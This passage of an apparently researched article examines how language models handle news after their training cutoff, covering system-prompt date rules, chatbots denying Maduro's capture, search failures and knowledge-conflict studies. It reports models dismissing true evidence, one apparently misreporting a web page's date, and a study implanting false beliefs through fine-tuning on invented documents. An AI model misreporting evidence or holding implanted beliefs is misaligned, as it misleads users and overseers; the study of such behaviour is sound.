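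That reminder is only correct until the end of the year. If a developer pasted it into an app in December 2025 and forgot about it, the app would have been giving the model the wrong year a month later. Software that fills in the date automatically avoids this. Even a correct date may not be enough, because when the system prompt gave the year in the Stanford tests, only some models reliably stated it.

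Google also warns developers that Gemini 3 may revert to its training data if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by claiming that crabs are fictional. If developers need the model to accept such a premise, Google advises them to state that the supplied context is the only source of truth for the session.

The advice is for hypothetical scenarios, but true news can contradict a model's training data in the same way. The instruction could therefore help a model accept a real report from 2026. It would also make the model more likely to accept a forged one, so it suits an app where the developer chooses the documents better than one where anyone can paste in text.

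### The rule in Claude's system prompt

Anthropic's instructions for later events are much more detailed, and they are easier to study because the company publishes the system prompts for its chat products. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) that no other major AI company does this. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic dates 1 September 2026, has a passage on the cutoff that deals with several errors.

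It begins with the cutoff, the end of June 2026, so the model doesn't have to estimate that date itself.

Claude should then answer as "a highly informed individual" in June 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date. This instruction gives the model one date for what it knows and another for the person it is talking to. Suppose someone asks in December 2026 who controls the US Congress. A well-informed person from June would know that an election was due in November, and would conclude that it had taken place but not know who had won. A model that only repeated what it knew in June would describe the election as still to come.

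The next instructions are for events that may have happened after the cutoff. The word "may" is useful because, when a model has no record of an event, it often can't distinguish one that is too recent from one that its training data barely covered.

The rule against confirming or denying claims about later events applies only to claims that Claude "can't verify without search". Claude should also mention its cutoff only when it is relevant, so an answer about cooking shouldn't end with a note about June 2026.

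The Fable 5.1 prompt also contains instructions that the Opus 5 prompts lack. Claude must say when it can't verify a web address, figure, name or fact that it gives, and should say it doesn't know when it has no real basis for an answer. These instructions are aimed at invented details and apply regardless of date.

Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a page that collects prompts from early 2026, contains an older version of the rule that is nearly twice as long. That version told Claude to avoid "agreeing with or denying" claims about things that happened after the cutoff, because Claude couldn't verify them with the search tool off. Read literally, it covered every such claim, whereas the newer version leaves out claims that Claude can verify without search, perhaps from information in its system prompt.

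The table compares several of these prompts. All of them also list Anthropic's current models, which gives the model a few facts from after its training cutoff.

| Prompt | Reliable cutoff | Time from cutoff to prompt | Later news described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 February 2026 | start of August 2025 | 6½ months | none |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | end of January 2026 | 2½ months | none |
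| Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | end of May 2026 | almost 2 months | suspension of two models |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | end of June 2026 | 2 months | none |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 9 November 2026 | end of January 2026 | 9 months | none |
| Claude Opus 5, 9 November 2026 | end of May 2026 | 5 months | suspension of two models |

The passage on the cutoff in Opus 5's prompt did not change between July and November. The prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 also include a note that users may switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages that give a different cutoff may be accurate. Without this note, Claude might mistake the other model's cutoff for its own or treat it as an error.

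These instructions apply to only some uses of Claude. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of each current prompt, used in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including all those with search on, use unpublished versions. Prompt updates don't apply to developers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface. Willison (2026) adds that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work.

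### Writing in particular events

The general rule leads to an awkward answer when the event concerns Anthropic itself. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company suspended access to both to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Claude Opus 5 came out in July with a cutoff at the end of May, so its training data covered none of this. Someone who asked Anthropic's own chatbot about the suspension would have got a polite refusal to confirm it, or even a denial.

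The launch-day prompt in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the dates, explains that the events came after the model's training data and that Claude "knows about them only from this notice", and instructs Claude to confirm them if asked. It adds that Claude doesn't deny that the suspension happened. When Claude can search, it should also look for newer information, because the situation may have changed since Anthropic wrote the notice. Willison (2026) quoted the passage in August as a way to keep Claude from giving incorrect answers about the export controls.

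The notice is consistent with the rule against confirming later claims because it provides the required way to check a claim without a search. The explicit instruction not to deny the event suggests that Anthropic had either seen Opus 5 deny it or thought that it probably would.

According to Willison, an earlier notice in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and was inaugurated on 20 January 2025. Without it, he writes, the model would deny this, because of its cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the notice for Opus 4.7, whose cutoff was a year after the inauguration.

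If Willison is right, part of the trouble was that the model had learned something true about 2020 that made a true statement about 2025 look like a familiar falsehood. A rule about events after the cutoff might not have helped. Anthropic gave August 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was released in the same month as Opus 4.6. If the cutoff for Opus 4.6 was also later than January 2025, the inauguration happened before the cutoff.

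Notices like these work for a handful of facts. The one about the suspension is about 140 words long, so a hundred notices of that length would add about 14,000 words to every conversation, nearly all of them irrelevant to any one user. One sentence per event, like the one about Trump, would cut this to under 2,000 words. But Anthropic would still have to guess which events people will ask about, and it couldn't cover local elections, company takeovers or sports results. A written notice makes most sense for an event that many users will mention and the model is likely to deny.

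Even then, Anthropic doesn't add the notice to every system prompt. The November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has no notice about the suspension, although it happened more than four months after that model's cutoff. A user who asks about the suspension may therefore get a confirmation from Opus 5 and "I can't know either way" from Opus 4.7. The Fable 5.1 prompt has no notice either. That model's knowledge should include the suspension, but its cutoff is the day before Anthropic restored access.

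Someone also has to keep the notices current. The Opus 5 prompt of 30 October lists Claude Fable 5.1 among the newest models, and the version of 9 November in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) replaces it with Fable 5.2. The November version still has an outdated passage, written for launch, which explains that Anthropic may redirect some questions from Fable 5 to Opus 5 and that users may find this confusing because "it's very recent!"

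The passage also quotes Anthropic's blog post as saying Opus 5 answers the redirected questions, but Anthropic's launch page names Claude Opus 4.8. A model that repeated this quotation exactly would misquote the original page and could not discover the error without a search.

### One election result in five contexts

Lee Jae-myung won South Korea's presidential election on 3 June 2025. Suppose a user mentions this on 28 June 2025 to a model with a June 2024 cutoff, the same two dates as in OpenAI's sample message. The model has learned that Lee lost the 2022 election to Yoon Suk Yeol, whose term was due to end in 2027. It has no record of Yoon's impeachment in December 2024 or of the early election that followed his removal.

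The replies below are invented illustrations. No model produced them.

| What the context contains | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| No date | "That isn't correct. Lee lost to Yoon Suk Yeol in 2022, and the next presidential election is in 2027." |
| The date | "It is June 2025, and South Korea won't elect a president until 2027. You may be thinking of the parliamentary election that Lee's party won." |
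| The date and the cutoff | "My information is a year old, so there may have been an early election since then. You are probably right." |
| The date, the cutoff and the rule | "I can't confirm or rule that out, because it would have happened after June 2024. Yoon was president then. A web search would settle it." |
| All of these and a notice about the election | "Yes, Lee won the early election on 3 June 2025." |

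The current date alone doesn't help here, because the model still treats its knowledge of the election calendar as up to date. It also has to know its training cutoff to see that a year of events is missing. Without the current date, even a good estimate of how long ago its training ended would only suggest that something might have changed.

A model that is told the date and its training cutoff can give a sensible answer, but it might still deny the result, or accept it and make up the winning margin. The rule is meant to prevent both mistakes, but it also prohibits "You are probably right", which is the better answer.

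### What neutrality costs

People who mention the result of a national election in passing are usually right. Suppose 95 out of 100 such reports are true and the model has no record of any of the elections. The table shows what would happen if the model applied the same policy to all 100 reports.

| Policy | True reports denied | False reports confirmed | True reports left unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
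| Deny anything without a record | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirm anything a user reports | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Neither confirm nor deny | 0 | 0 | 95 |

Under the neutral policy, the model makes no false statements, but it fails to confirm 95 true reports in order to avoid confirming five false ones. In this example the odds that a report is true are 19 to 1, and the missing record doesn't change them. A reply that treats both possibilities alike is therefore too cautious.

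This drawback is acceptable in some cases. People invent deaths, arrests and quotations much more often than election results, and a screenshot of a well-known chatbot confirming a hoax can spread widely. Guo and colleagues also found that models tend to agree with what they are told. A user who gets a neutral answer can usually check the news in a minute or turn on search, while one who gets a confident false answer may see no reason to check.

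The rule is harder to defend when the user supplies good evidence. If the user attaches the election commission's official results and reports from several newspapers, a highly informed person from June 2024 who read them would conclude that Lee had won. A model that followed the neutral rule strictly could still decline to confirm it, because anyone can forge a document and the model can't check these without a search. Anthropic's two instructions then conflict, and the Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't state which should take priority.

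A model can do many tasks without confirming that a later event happened. For example, it can answer "If Lee won, his party now holds both the presidency and parliament." To edit Alice Blair's newsletter, Gemini 3 only had to treat it as a report about the real world, and a rule about what a model confirms might not have made it do so. A developer could add an instruction to treat accounts of later events as real unless there is a specific reason to doubt them.

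Anthropic's published prompts don't show how often Claude follows the rule or how many errors the rule prevents. An outside group could find out by giving one model the same true and invented reports in each of the five contexts, with and without supporting documents. The group would then count the denials, the false confirmations and the true reports left unconfirmed.

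## Search tools: when they are used and whether the results are believed

With a search tool, a model can look up any later event, so the developer doesn't have to guess which ones users will ask about. A search tool settled Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3 within one reply. But a search helps only if the model runs it, words the query well, finds a relevant page and accepts the information on it.

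### Five steps, and how a wrong date affects them

The developer's software describes the search tool in the model's context. The model can then answer or write a query. If it writes a query, the software runs it and adds a list of results to the context, usually titles with short extracts called snippets. The model can then open pages, search again or answer. In some products, separate software (a router) helps decide whether a question needs a search.

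The table shows what could go wrong if a model in 2026 takes the year to be 2024.

| Step | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | The model treats its knowledge as current and answers from memory |
| Write the query | It adds "2024" or the name of someone who has since left office |
| Choose pages | It prefers older pages, which agree with what it learned in training |
| Accept or discount them | It takes new dates for mistakes, fiction or a test |
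| Answer | It gives an old fact as current, or calls a current one speculative |

The first step has a circular weakness. Suppose that a search costs *c* in money and delay, that a wrong answer costs *L*, and that searching always finds the right answer. If *q* is the probability that the answer from memory is wrong, a search is worthwhile when

*q* × *L* > *c*

If a wrong answer is a hundred times as bad as a search, the model should search whenever *q*, the probability that its answer from memory is wrong, is above 1%. When asked who governs a country, a model that estimates its training ended last week might put *q* at 0.1% and answer without searching. A model that estimates its information is 15 months old might put *q* at 10% and search. These numbers are invented. The difficulty is that the model has to estimate *q* from the same old knowledge that the search would correct, so a model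 that assigns almost no probability to an event has little reason to look it up.

Searching every time would avoid this, but it is slow and expensive, and it can introduce other errors. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on questions that have an answer, but worse at declining to answer those that don't.

### The morning of Maduro's capture

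US forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, the technology magazine WIRED asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It tested the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because most people use those, and Perplexity, a search product that advertises real-time answers. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes much of WIRED's report.

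ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It said that Maduro was still in power and that the user had probably mixed up real events with sensational headlines, social media misinformation or talk of sanctions. Perplexity also rejected the question's premise, saying that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

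The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom WIRED had asked for comment, writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT and Perplexity mishandled the news but Claude and Google's Gemini did not.

WIRED described the wrong answers as "expected behavior", since a model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it tested. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University objected to this in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). When the centre put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI had probably not retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff was the same. The centre concluded that the product is inconsistent about when it searches. The article argues that if a company advertises live search,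 failing to use it for a plain question about current events is "a product defect".

The cutoff explains why the model hadn't learned about the raid in training, but not why a product with a search tool answered without using it. Claude and Gemini also have training cutoffs, and they handled the same question on the same morning. The centre's repeat of the test is weaker evidence than it looks, because by 5 January there was much more coverage for a search to find, and OpenAI could have changed the product's instructions or its router after the bad publicity. The missing search doesn't explain the flat denial either, since a model that can't look something up can still say it doesn't know.

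Perplexity gave a more specific explanation. According to CJR, a company spokesperson told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR took this to mean that the product used less computing power on the question and may have answered from old data. If the system flagged the question because the event sounded unlikely, it used less computing power for the same reason that the question needed a search.

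Other people had the same trouble with ChatGPT that day. *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV, reports that ChatGPT denied the capture for most of 3 January, and that users complained it had called their screenshots of the news fake. About 24 hours later, its answers were correct.

Chatbots had failed a similar test in July 2024, when Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential election. In the first hour after his announcement, almost all popular chatbots either denied that he had dropped out or declined to answer, according to a press report summarised in the Benton Institute's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots*.

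### How often products decide to search

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) used 400 multiple-choice questions to measure how often a product skips a search it needs. Half were about widely known facts, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half came from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed to be later than the models' training data. One of these asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Every question offered "not enough information" as an option.

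GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast ran searches on 90% to 92% of the news questions, but on only two of the 200 general ones. Mistral Small ran searches on 39 of the 191 news questions with usable results and got 38 of those right. It didn't search on the other 152, and for 90 of them it chose "not enough information", so a model can indicate that it lacks a fact and still not search for it.

The wording of a question also mattered. About 58% of the news questions contained a hint of the time, such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 general questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each product by the share of news questions it searched for and answered correctly, minus the share it didn't search for (apart from a few correct, well-reasoned answers). GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time hint and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. These products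 seem to search partly because a question looks topical. WIRED's question, as Slashdot reports it, contained no year and no word like "today".

The comparison between products is rough. Mistral Small was instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts it didn't know, but a fault in the test software kept the same instruction from reaching GPT-5 mini. The software also couldn't reliably detect searches by the other two products, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All five models are at least a year old.

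*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites another test, in which four models ran a search on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that required one, rates similar to those of the two better products. The user therefore gets an answer from memory on roughly one such question in ten.

### Queries and unopened pages

Walters and colleagues describe a failure at the next two steps. They told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name and job title, got 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes, citing an outdated article on the company's site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

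The query contained the old answer, so it favoured pages about Chriss. A search for "PayPal CEO" with the current year might have found Lores at once. Here the user supplied the outdated name, but a model that builds its queries from memory can make the same mistake on its own. Google's suggested instruction about dates in search queries addresses the related problem of putting the wrong year in a query.

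The PayPal question was one of a large set about 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, such as a footballer's club or the text of a drug label. With OpenAI's own search tool, Luna gave the current answer to 93.5% of the plain questions it didn't decline. Across all question types, it opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it searched.

The researchers then gave Luna and six configurations of open models identical lists of ten results for each question, always including a page with the right answer. When a model relied on snippets alone, 6.4% of its answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. For sports questions, the open models' rates were 20.2% with snippets alone and 2.1% with an opened and cited page.

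Models may skip pages more often on certain kinds of question, so these figures don't prove that reading the page prevents the error. A further experiment gives stronger evidence. When two of the open models had to find the page themselves, they endorsed an outdated sports claim 14 times out of 50 and 11 times out of 47. With the same page already in the prompt, the first endorsed it 0 times out of 50 and the second once out of 50. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

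All these prompts stated the date, so giving a model the correct date isn't enough to prevent outdated answers. Some models that seem to disbelieve a recent change may never have opened the page reporting it.

### Same-day news in six chatbots

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of chatbots with search on recent news. For 14 days in February 2026, the team collected articles from six regional BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into 150 multiple-choice questions a day, each stating the current date and offering five options. Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions, typically within 24 hours of the article's publication.

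The team also asked four of the chatbots English questions with a false detail inserted, such as a statistic credited to the wrong organisation. These questions had a sixth option, "insufficient information to answer".

| Model | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, false detail inserted | False details noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
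| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | about 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

The first column is probably higher than what ordinary users get, because accuracy fell from about 87% to 70% or 71% when the team repeated the test without answer options on a single day in April. Still, two models from Gemini 3, the family that had refused to believe Karpathy, correctly answered well over 90% of questions about the previous day's news when given both search and the date. With search turned off, the models answered only 51% to 61% of the US and Canadian questions correctly.

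Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors into eight types by majority vote.

| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found no relevant content, or too little | 581 | 38.8% |
| Found a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| Gave an answer in an unusable format | 137 | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs | 123 | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5% |
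| Misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% |
| Confused time periods or gave outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualification, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

Suzgun and colleagues attribute the errors in the first two rows, 71.5% of the total, to retrieval. In one example, a Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while the English sources a model found gave 10% to 12%. Accuracy on Hindi questions was 79%, about ten points lower than for any other language. The researchers conclude that better retrieval would help more than better reasoning. But the model itself writes the queries and selects the sources, as they note, so a "retrieval" error can be the model's fault.

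None of the eight error types is denial that an event happened. The closest two, overriding the evidence and confusing time periods, together account for 150 errors, or 1.2% of the 12,600 answers. Gemini 3 Pro overrode evidence in 21.2% of its errors, a much higher share than any other model, but that is only about 28 of its 2,100 answers. The first row could also include some denials, because a model that doubted an event and didn't search for it would have found no relevant content.

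The study's design was also unlikely to reveal denial. Every ordinary question stated the date, treated the event as real and offered five answers that did the same, so a model could pick the right option even if it classified the article as fiction. The study therefore shows that models with search can usually answer well-posed questions, but it does not show how a chatbot responds when a user mentions startling news without a date.

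The questions with false details tested for the opposite error, and GPT-5 treated 64% of the falsehoods as true in its answers. Training it to challenge more premises would probably raise its score on these questions, but could also produce more answers like the one ChatGPT gave about Maduro. A chatbot that checked each premise against search results could avoid both errors, provided it relied on the results.

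### Discounting what the search found

The clearest reports of a model finding the news and then doubting it are anecdotes, such as the reasoning traces in which Gemini 3 mistook search results for satire. On 5 January 2026, a writer for the Indian news site Republic World (2026) asked four chatbots about the capture. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. ChatGPT drew on news reports of the capture but called them speculative, although the Tow Center got a correct answer from it the same day. The difference may have come from how each person worded the question.

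A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Time craziness from the past* (2025), describes Gemini 2.5 saying that it was May 2024 despite several kinds of evidence against this. When the user gave the date as 29 March 2025, the model wrote about a hypothetical future and called Donald Trump's current presidency speculative. The user then gave it a link to a website that shows the time, and the model said that it had read the page and that the date there was May 2024. It dismissed a screenshot of the user's phone as "hypothetical".

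The post doesn't include the output of the plugin that fetched the web page, so we can't tell whether the model rejected the evidence or never received it. The model appears to have misreported the page to stay consistent with its own date. A simpler possibility is that the plugin, which was part of another company's app, failed to supply the date. If it returned nothing, or returned the page without the time, the model had no date to read and made one up.

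Walters and colleagues looked inside three open models for signs that the evidence was being outweighed. Their prompts contained a fact sheet naming a footballer's old club, and one version also included his current Wikipedia page, which named his new club. The model then completed a sentence about where he plays. At each layer, the researchers converted the model's activations into scores for possible next words and compared the scores for the two clubs.

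When Qwen3-8B answered correctly, the new club's score passed the old club's in the upper layers and stayed higher. When it answered wrongly, the new club's score was higher at first, but the old club's passed it in the last layers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern, while in Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers the old club's score was higher throughout. The page raised the new club's score even when the models answered wrongly, but it lowered the old club's score much less than when they answered correctly, and in Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers it didn't lower it at all.

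The model had thus processed the evidence, but the evidence didn't determine its answer. However, the old club was also in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't separate what the model learned in training from what it had just read. The scores also describe what happened in the failed cases without explaining why. To find the cause, the researchers would have to alter the activations and see whether the answer changed.

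Repeating the instructions helped somewhat in a separate task, where models had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. When the software restated the full prompt after each page a model opened, the models passed 41 of the 157 checks they had previously failed. In long searches, some evidence may lose its effect because the question is so far back in the context.

### Dates in code

Coding agents are language models that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. They can get the date without searching the web by running a single command that reads the computer's clock. But a model that already assumes a particular year may not run that command.

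In *When asking cursor to add the current date to documents* (2025), a user of the code editor Cursor reports asking it to insert the day's date, 7 October 2025. It wrote 27 January 2025 instead, in several files, in the changelog (the record of changes to a program) and on web pages. The user noticed only when checking the files by hand. After the user corrected the mistake, it did not recur that day. Cursor was choosing the model automatically, so the report doesn't identify the model responsible.

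Other forum members called this a common problem with language models. One recommended connecting a tool that supplies the date or asking the model to get it from the computer's command line. The same member had noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed less prone to the error. Another advised never trusting a model to know the date, even after telling it earlier in the session.

A wrong date in a file stays there instead of affecting just one answer, as it would in a chat. It can put a changelog out of order or make a new web page look eight months old. The next agent to open the project may also find a recent-looking entry dated January and take it as evidence of the current date.

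An agent could make a similar error with names. Code that uses a newly released model or software library has to include its exact name or version number. If that name is missing from the agent's training data, the agent may treat it as a typo and substitute an older one. Gemini 3 doubted that GPT-5 was a real model while editing Alice Blair's newsletter, and in a coding task the same doubt could lead it to change a working setting. This is an inference from how models treat unfamiliar names in text, as the Cursor report concerns only dates. Programmers can reduce the risk by having the agent check unfamiliar names against the supplier's current documentation before changing them.

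## Whether a refusal shows a belief stored in the weights

Gemini 3 kept denying to Karpathy that 2025 had arrived, as a person with a firm but mistaken belief might. Causes other than a belief stored in the weights could produce the same text, and they call for different remedies. For example, the model may discount what its user tells it, in which case it needs evidence from another source, or it may be repeating a reply learned in post-training, in which case it needs different training. Researchers have measured how models weigh supplied facts against learned ones and how deeply models hold implanted facts, but they have barely begun to apply these tests to the current date.

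*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses "belief" to mean that a model behaves as if a fact were true. In this sense, a model believes that it is 2024 if it uses that year in its calculations and plans as well as in its answer to a direct question. This use of the word leaves open whether the model has any inner experience.

### Four readings of a denial

Suppose a model with training data up to 2024 denies that it is 2026. The denial may come from a stored belief, where the weights hold something that amounts to "it is 2024" and the evidence in the context is too weak to outweigh it. It may come from distrust, where the model rejects the evidence as a trick by the user or part of a test. It may come from habit, where post-training has taught the model to give a certain year or correct surprising claims without weighing the evidence. Or the model may have separate dispositions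 for stating the year, choosing verb tenses and judging news, with no single belief behind them.

| Reading | The system prompt gives the right date | Someone adds better evidence | The question is indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored belief | Denials become rarer, but a strong belief survives | Denials become rarer as the evidence gets stronger | The old year affects these answers too |
| Distrust | It helps if the model trusts the prompt | Only evidence from an independent source helps | The old year has little effect if nothing looks suspicious |
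| Habit | It helps if post-training included such prompts | It makes little difference | The denial disappears, because the question no longer resembles the training examples |
| Separate dispositions | Some answers change and others don't | Some answers change and others don't | The year varies with the type of question |

Karpathy's conversation fits most of these rows, so a single case like it does little to show which reading is correct. More than one reading can also be true at once. For example, a model working from an outdated year might treat an article as unreliable for that reason.

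### Stored facts against supplied ones

Experiments on this conflict began with altered passages. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained the language model T5 to answer questions from a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. The model still gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases when its training questions were general, and in up to 75% when they were about the news. Versions with more weights did this more often. But training on altered passages made the problem negligible, so a model's reliance on its stored facts depends partly on how its developer trains it.

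Swapping one name often produces nonsense, such as a sentence in which London is the capital of the United States and has the Washington Monument. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models were rejecting the nonsense rather than the new fact. They asked models for an answer and the reasons for it, then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. They kept only questions on which a model's own answer was stable.

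The table shows how often two of the models kept their stored answer, as a share of replies that chose either the stored or the supplied answer.

| Passages for the stored answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |

Fluent evidence nearly always overrode the stored answer when every passage opposed it. When one passage agreed with GPT-4's stored answer and two opposed it, GPT-4 kept its answer half the time. With one passage on each side, it kept about 80% of its answers on the most popular subjects. A web search on a recent change often returns a similar mixture, because old pages stay online.

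Karpathy's evidence all supported one side, so by this pattern it should have persuaded Gemini 3 easily. One difference is that Xie and colleagues asked the models to answer from the passages, while Karpathy was arguing with Gemini 3 about whether the evidence was real.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. With each question they supplied a document in which they had altered the answer by an amount ranging from slight to absurd. The further the document's value was from the correct one, the less often the models adopted it. In one example, GPT-4o answered without the document that a congressman became chairman of a committee in 1975 (the correct year was 1976). It accepted 1965 from the document but kept to 1975 when the document gave 1899 or 2053.

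A model's preference for the document also fell as its confidence in its own answer rose, by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject, for every 10-point rise in the probability it assigned to that answer. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of questions and programming tasks, found the same link, reporting that models held on to well-known facts such as capital cities more firmly than to the winners of Olympic events.

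The models in ClashEval generally deferred to the document too often. They kept their own answer in only 4% to 7% of cases where the document alone was right, but where their own answer alone was right, GPT-4o switched to the document's wrong one in 61% of cases and Claude Opus in 31%. The news questions came from articles of March 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ends. The six models answered 6% to 11% of these questions correctly without a document and 91% to 97% with the correct one. But the questions, like those in the BBC News test, were worded as if the event had happened.

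These models are now old. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) reports a more recent experiment that includes GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The experiment compares passages that agree with a model's stored answer, passages that contradict it plausibly and passages that contradict it absurdly. One absurd passage attributes the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party.

When GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. When it was told to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower for absurd passages than for agreeing ones. In both cases, the source it was told to ignore still influenced its answers, and plausibility strongly affected which source it followed. A model may therefore be more likely to reject news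 that seems absurd given what it learned before its cutoff than to reject ordinary news, though real events are seldom as absurd as these passages.

### Why later events are a different kind of conflict

In most of these experiments, the supplied fact and the stored fact can't both be true. No amount of time could change which country the United States declared war on in 1917. An event after the cutoff usually involves no such contradiction. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes a changing fact by four items:

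(*q*, *a*<sub>old</sub>, *a*<sub>new</sub>, *t*<sub>update</sub>)

Here *q* is a question, *a*<sub>old</sub> is the answer that was correct before the time *t*<sub>update</sub>, and *a*<sub>new</sub> is the answer that is correct after it. For PayPal's chief executive, the old answer is Alex Chriss, the new one is Enrique Lores, and the update came on 1 March 2026. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* studies cases where the weights hold both answers, but when the update comes after a model's training cutoff, the weights hold only the old one.

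Chriss did run PayPal in 2025, so a model with a 2025 cutoff can accept the news about Lores without giving up anything it learned. It only has to drop the assumption that its answer is still current. Denying the news requires an extra premise, either that *t*<sub>update</sub> is still in the future or that nothing has changed since the model's training. So if a stored belief causes the denial, it is more likely to be about the date, or about how current the model's knowledge is, than about PayPal.

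ClashEval's results make the denials harder to explain by the strength of a stored year alone. GPT-4o accepted a document that gave a date ten years from its own answer. When a model assumes it is 2024 and a user says it is 2026, the gap is only two years. However, models may treat the current date differently from the dates of past events, and nobody has measured how the size of the gap affects whether they accept a different current year.

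It is also unclear whether changing facts are easier to override than fixed ones. According to *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026), one earlier study found that Wikipedia passages persuaded models less often on changing facts, while another found changing facts easier to update. The first study classified facts as changing by how often people edited the Wikipedia article, and as a result many of its "changing" facts had not changed. Both studies used only models with about seven billion weights.

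### How deeply a model holds a fact

Repeating a fact is weak evidence of believing it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed also testing whether a model uses the fact in related reasoning, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does other facts it has learned. They compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B: a persuasive system prompt, direct editing of the weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true.

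One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test related reasoning, the researchers asked the model to do tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. They challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue against it for four turns. For the internal test, they trained a probe, a simple classifier of a model's activations, to distinguish true statements from false ones.

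The model used most of the facts in related tasks when it had read them in its prompt or learned them from documents, but editing the weights mostly failed. When challenged, the model often abandoned facts from its prompt but usually kept those it had learned from documents. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning didn't weaken the facts learned from documents either. The exceptions were facts that contradicted basic science. A model trained to believe in a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the error in a text.

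The internal results were less clear. The ordinary probe classified most of the facts as true, including those given only in the prompt. A stricter probe, trained to find any difference between implanted and genuine facts, could still identify most of the implanted ones as false. It could not do so for false claims about events after the cutoff that the model had learned from documents, which makes sense because the model had learned nothing that contradicted them.

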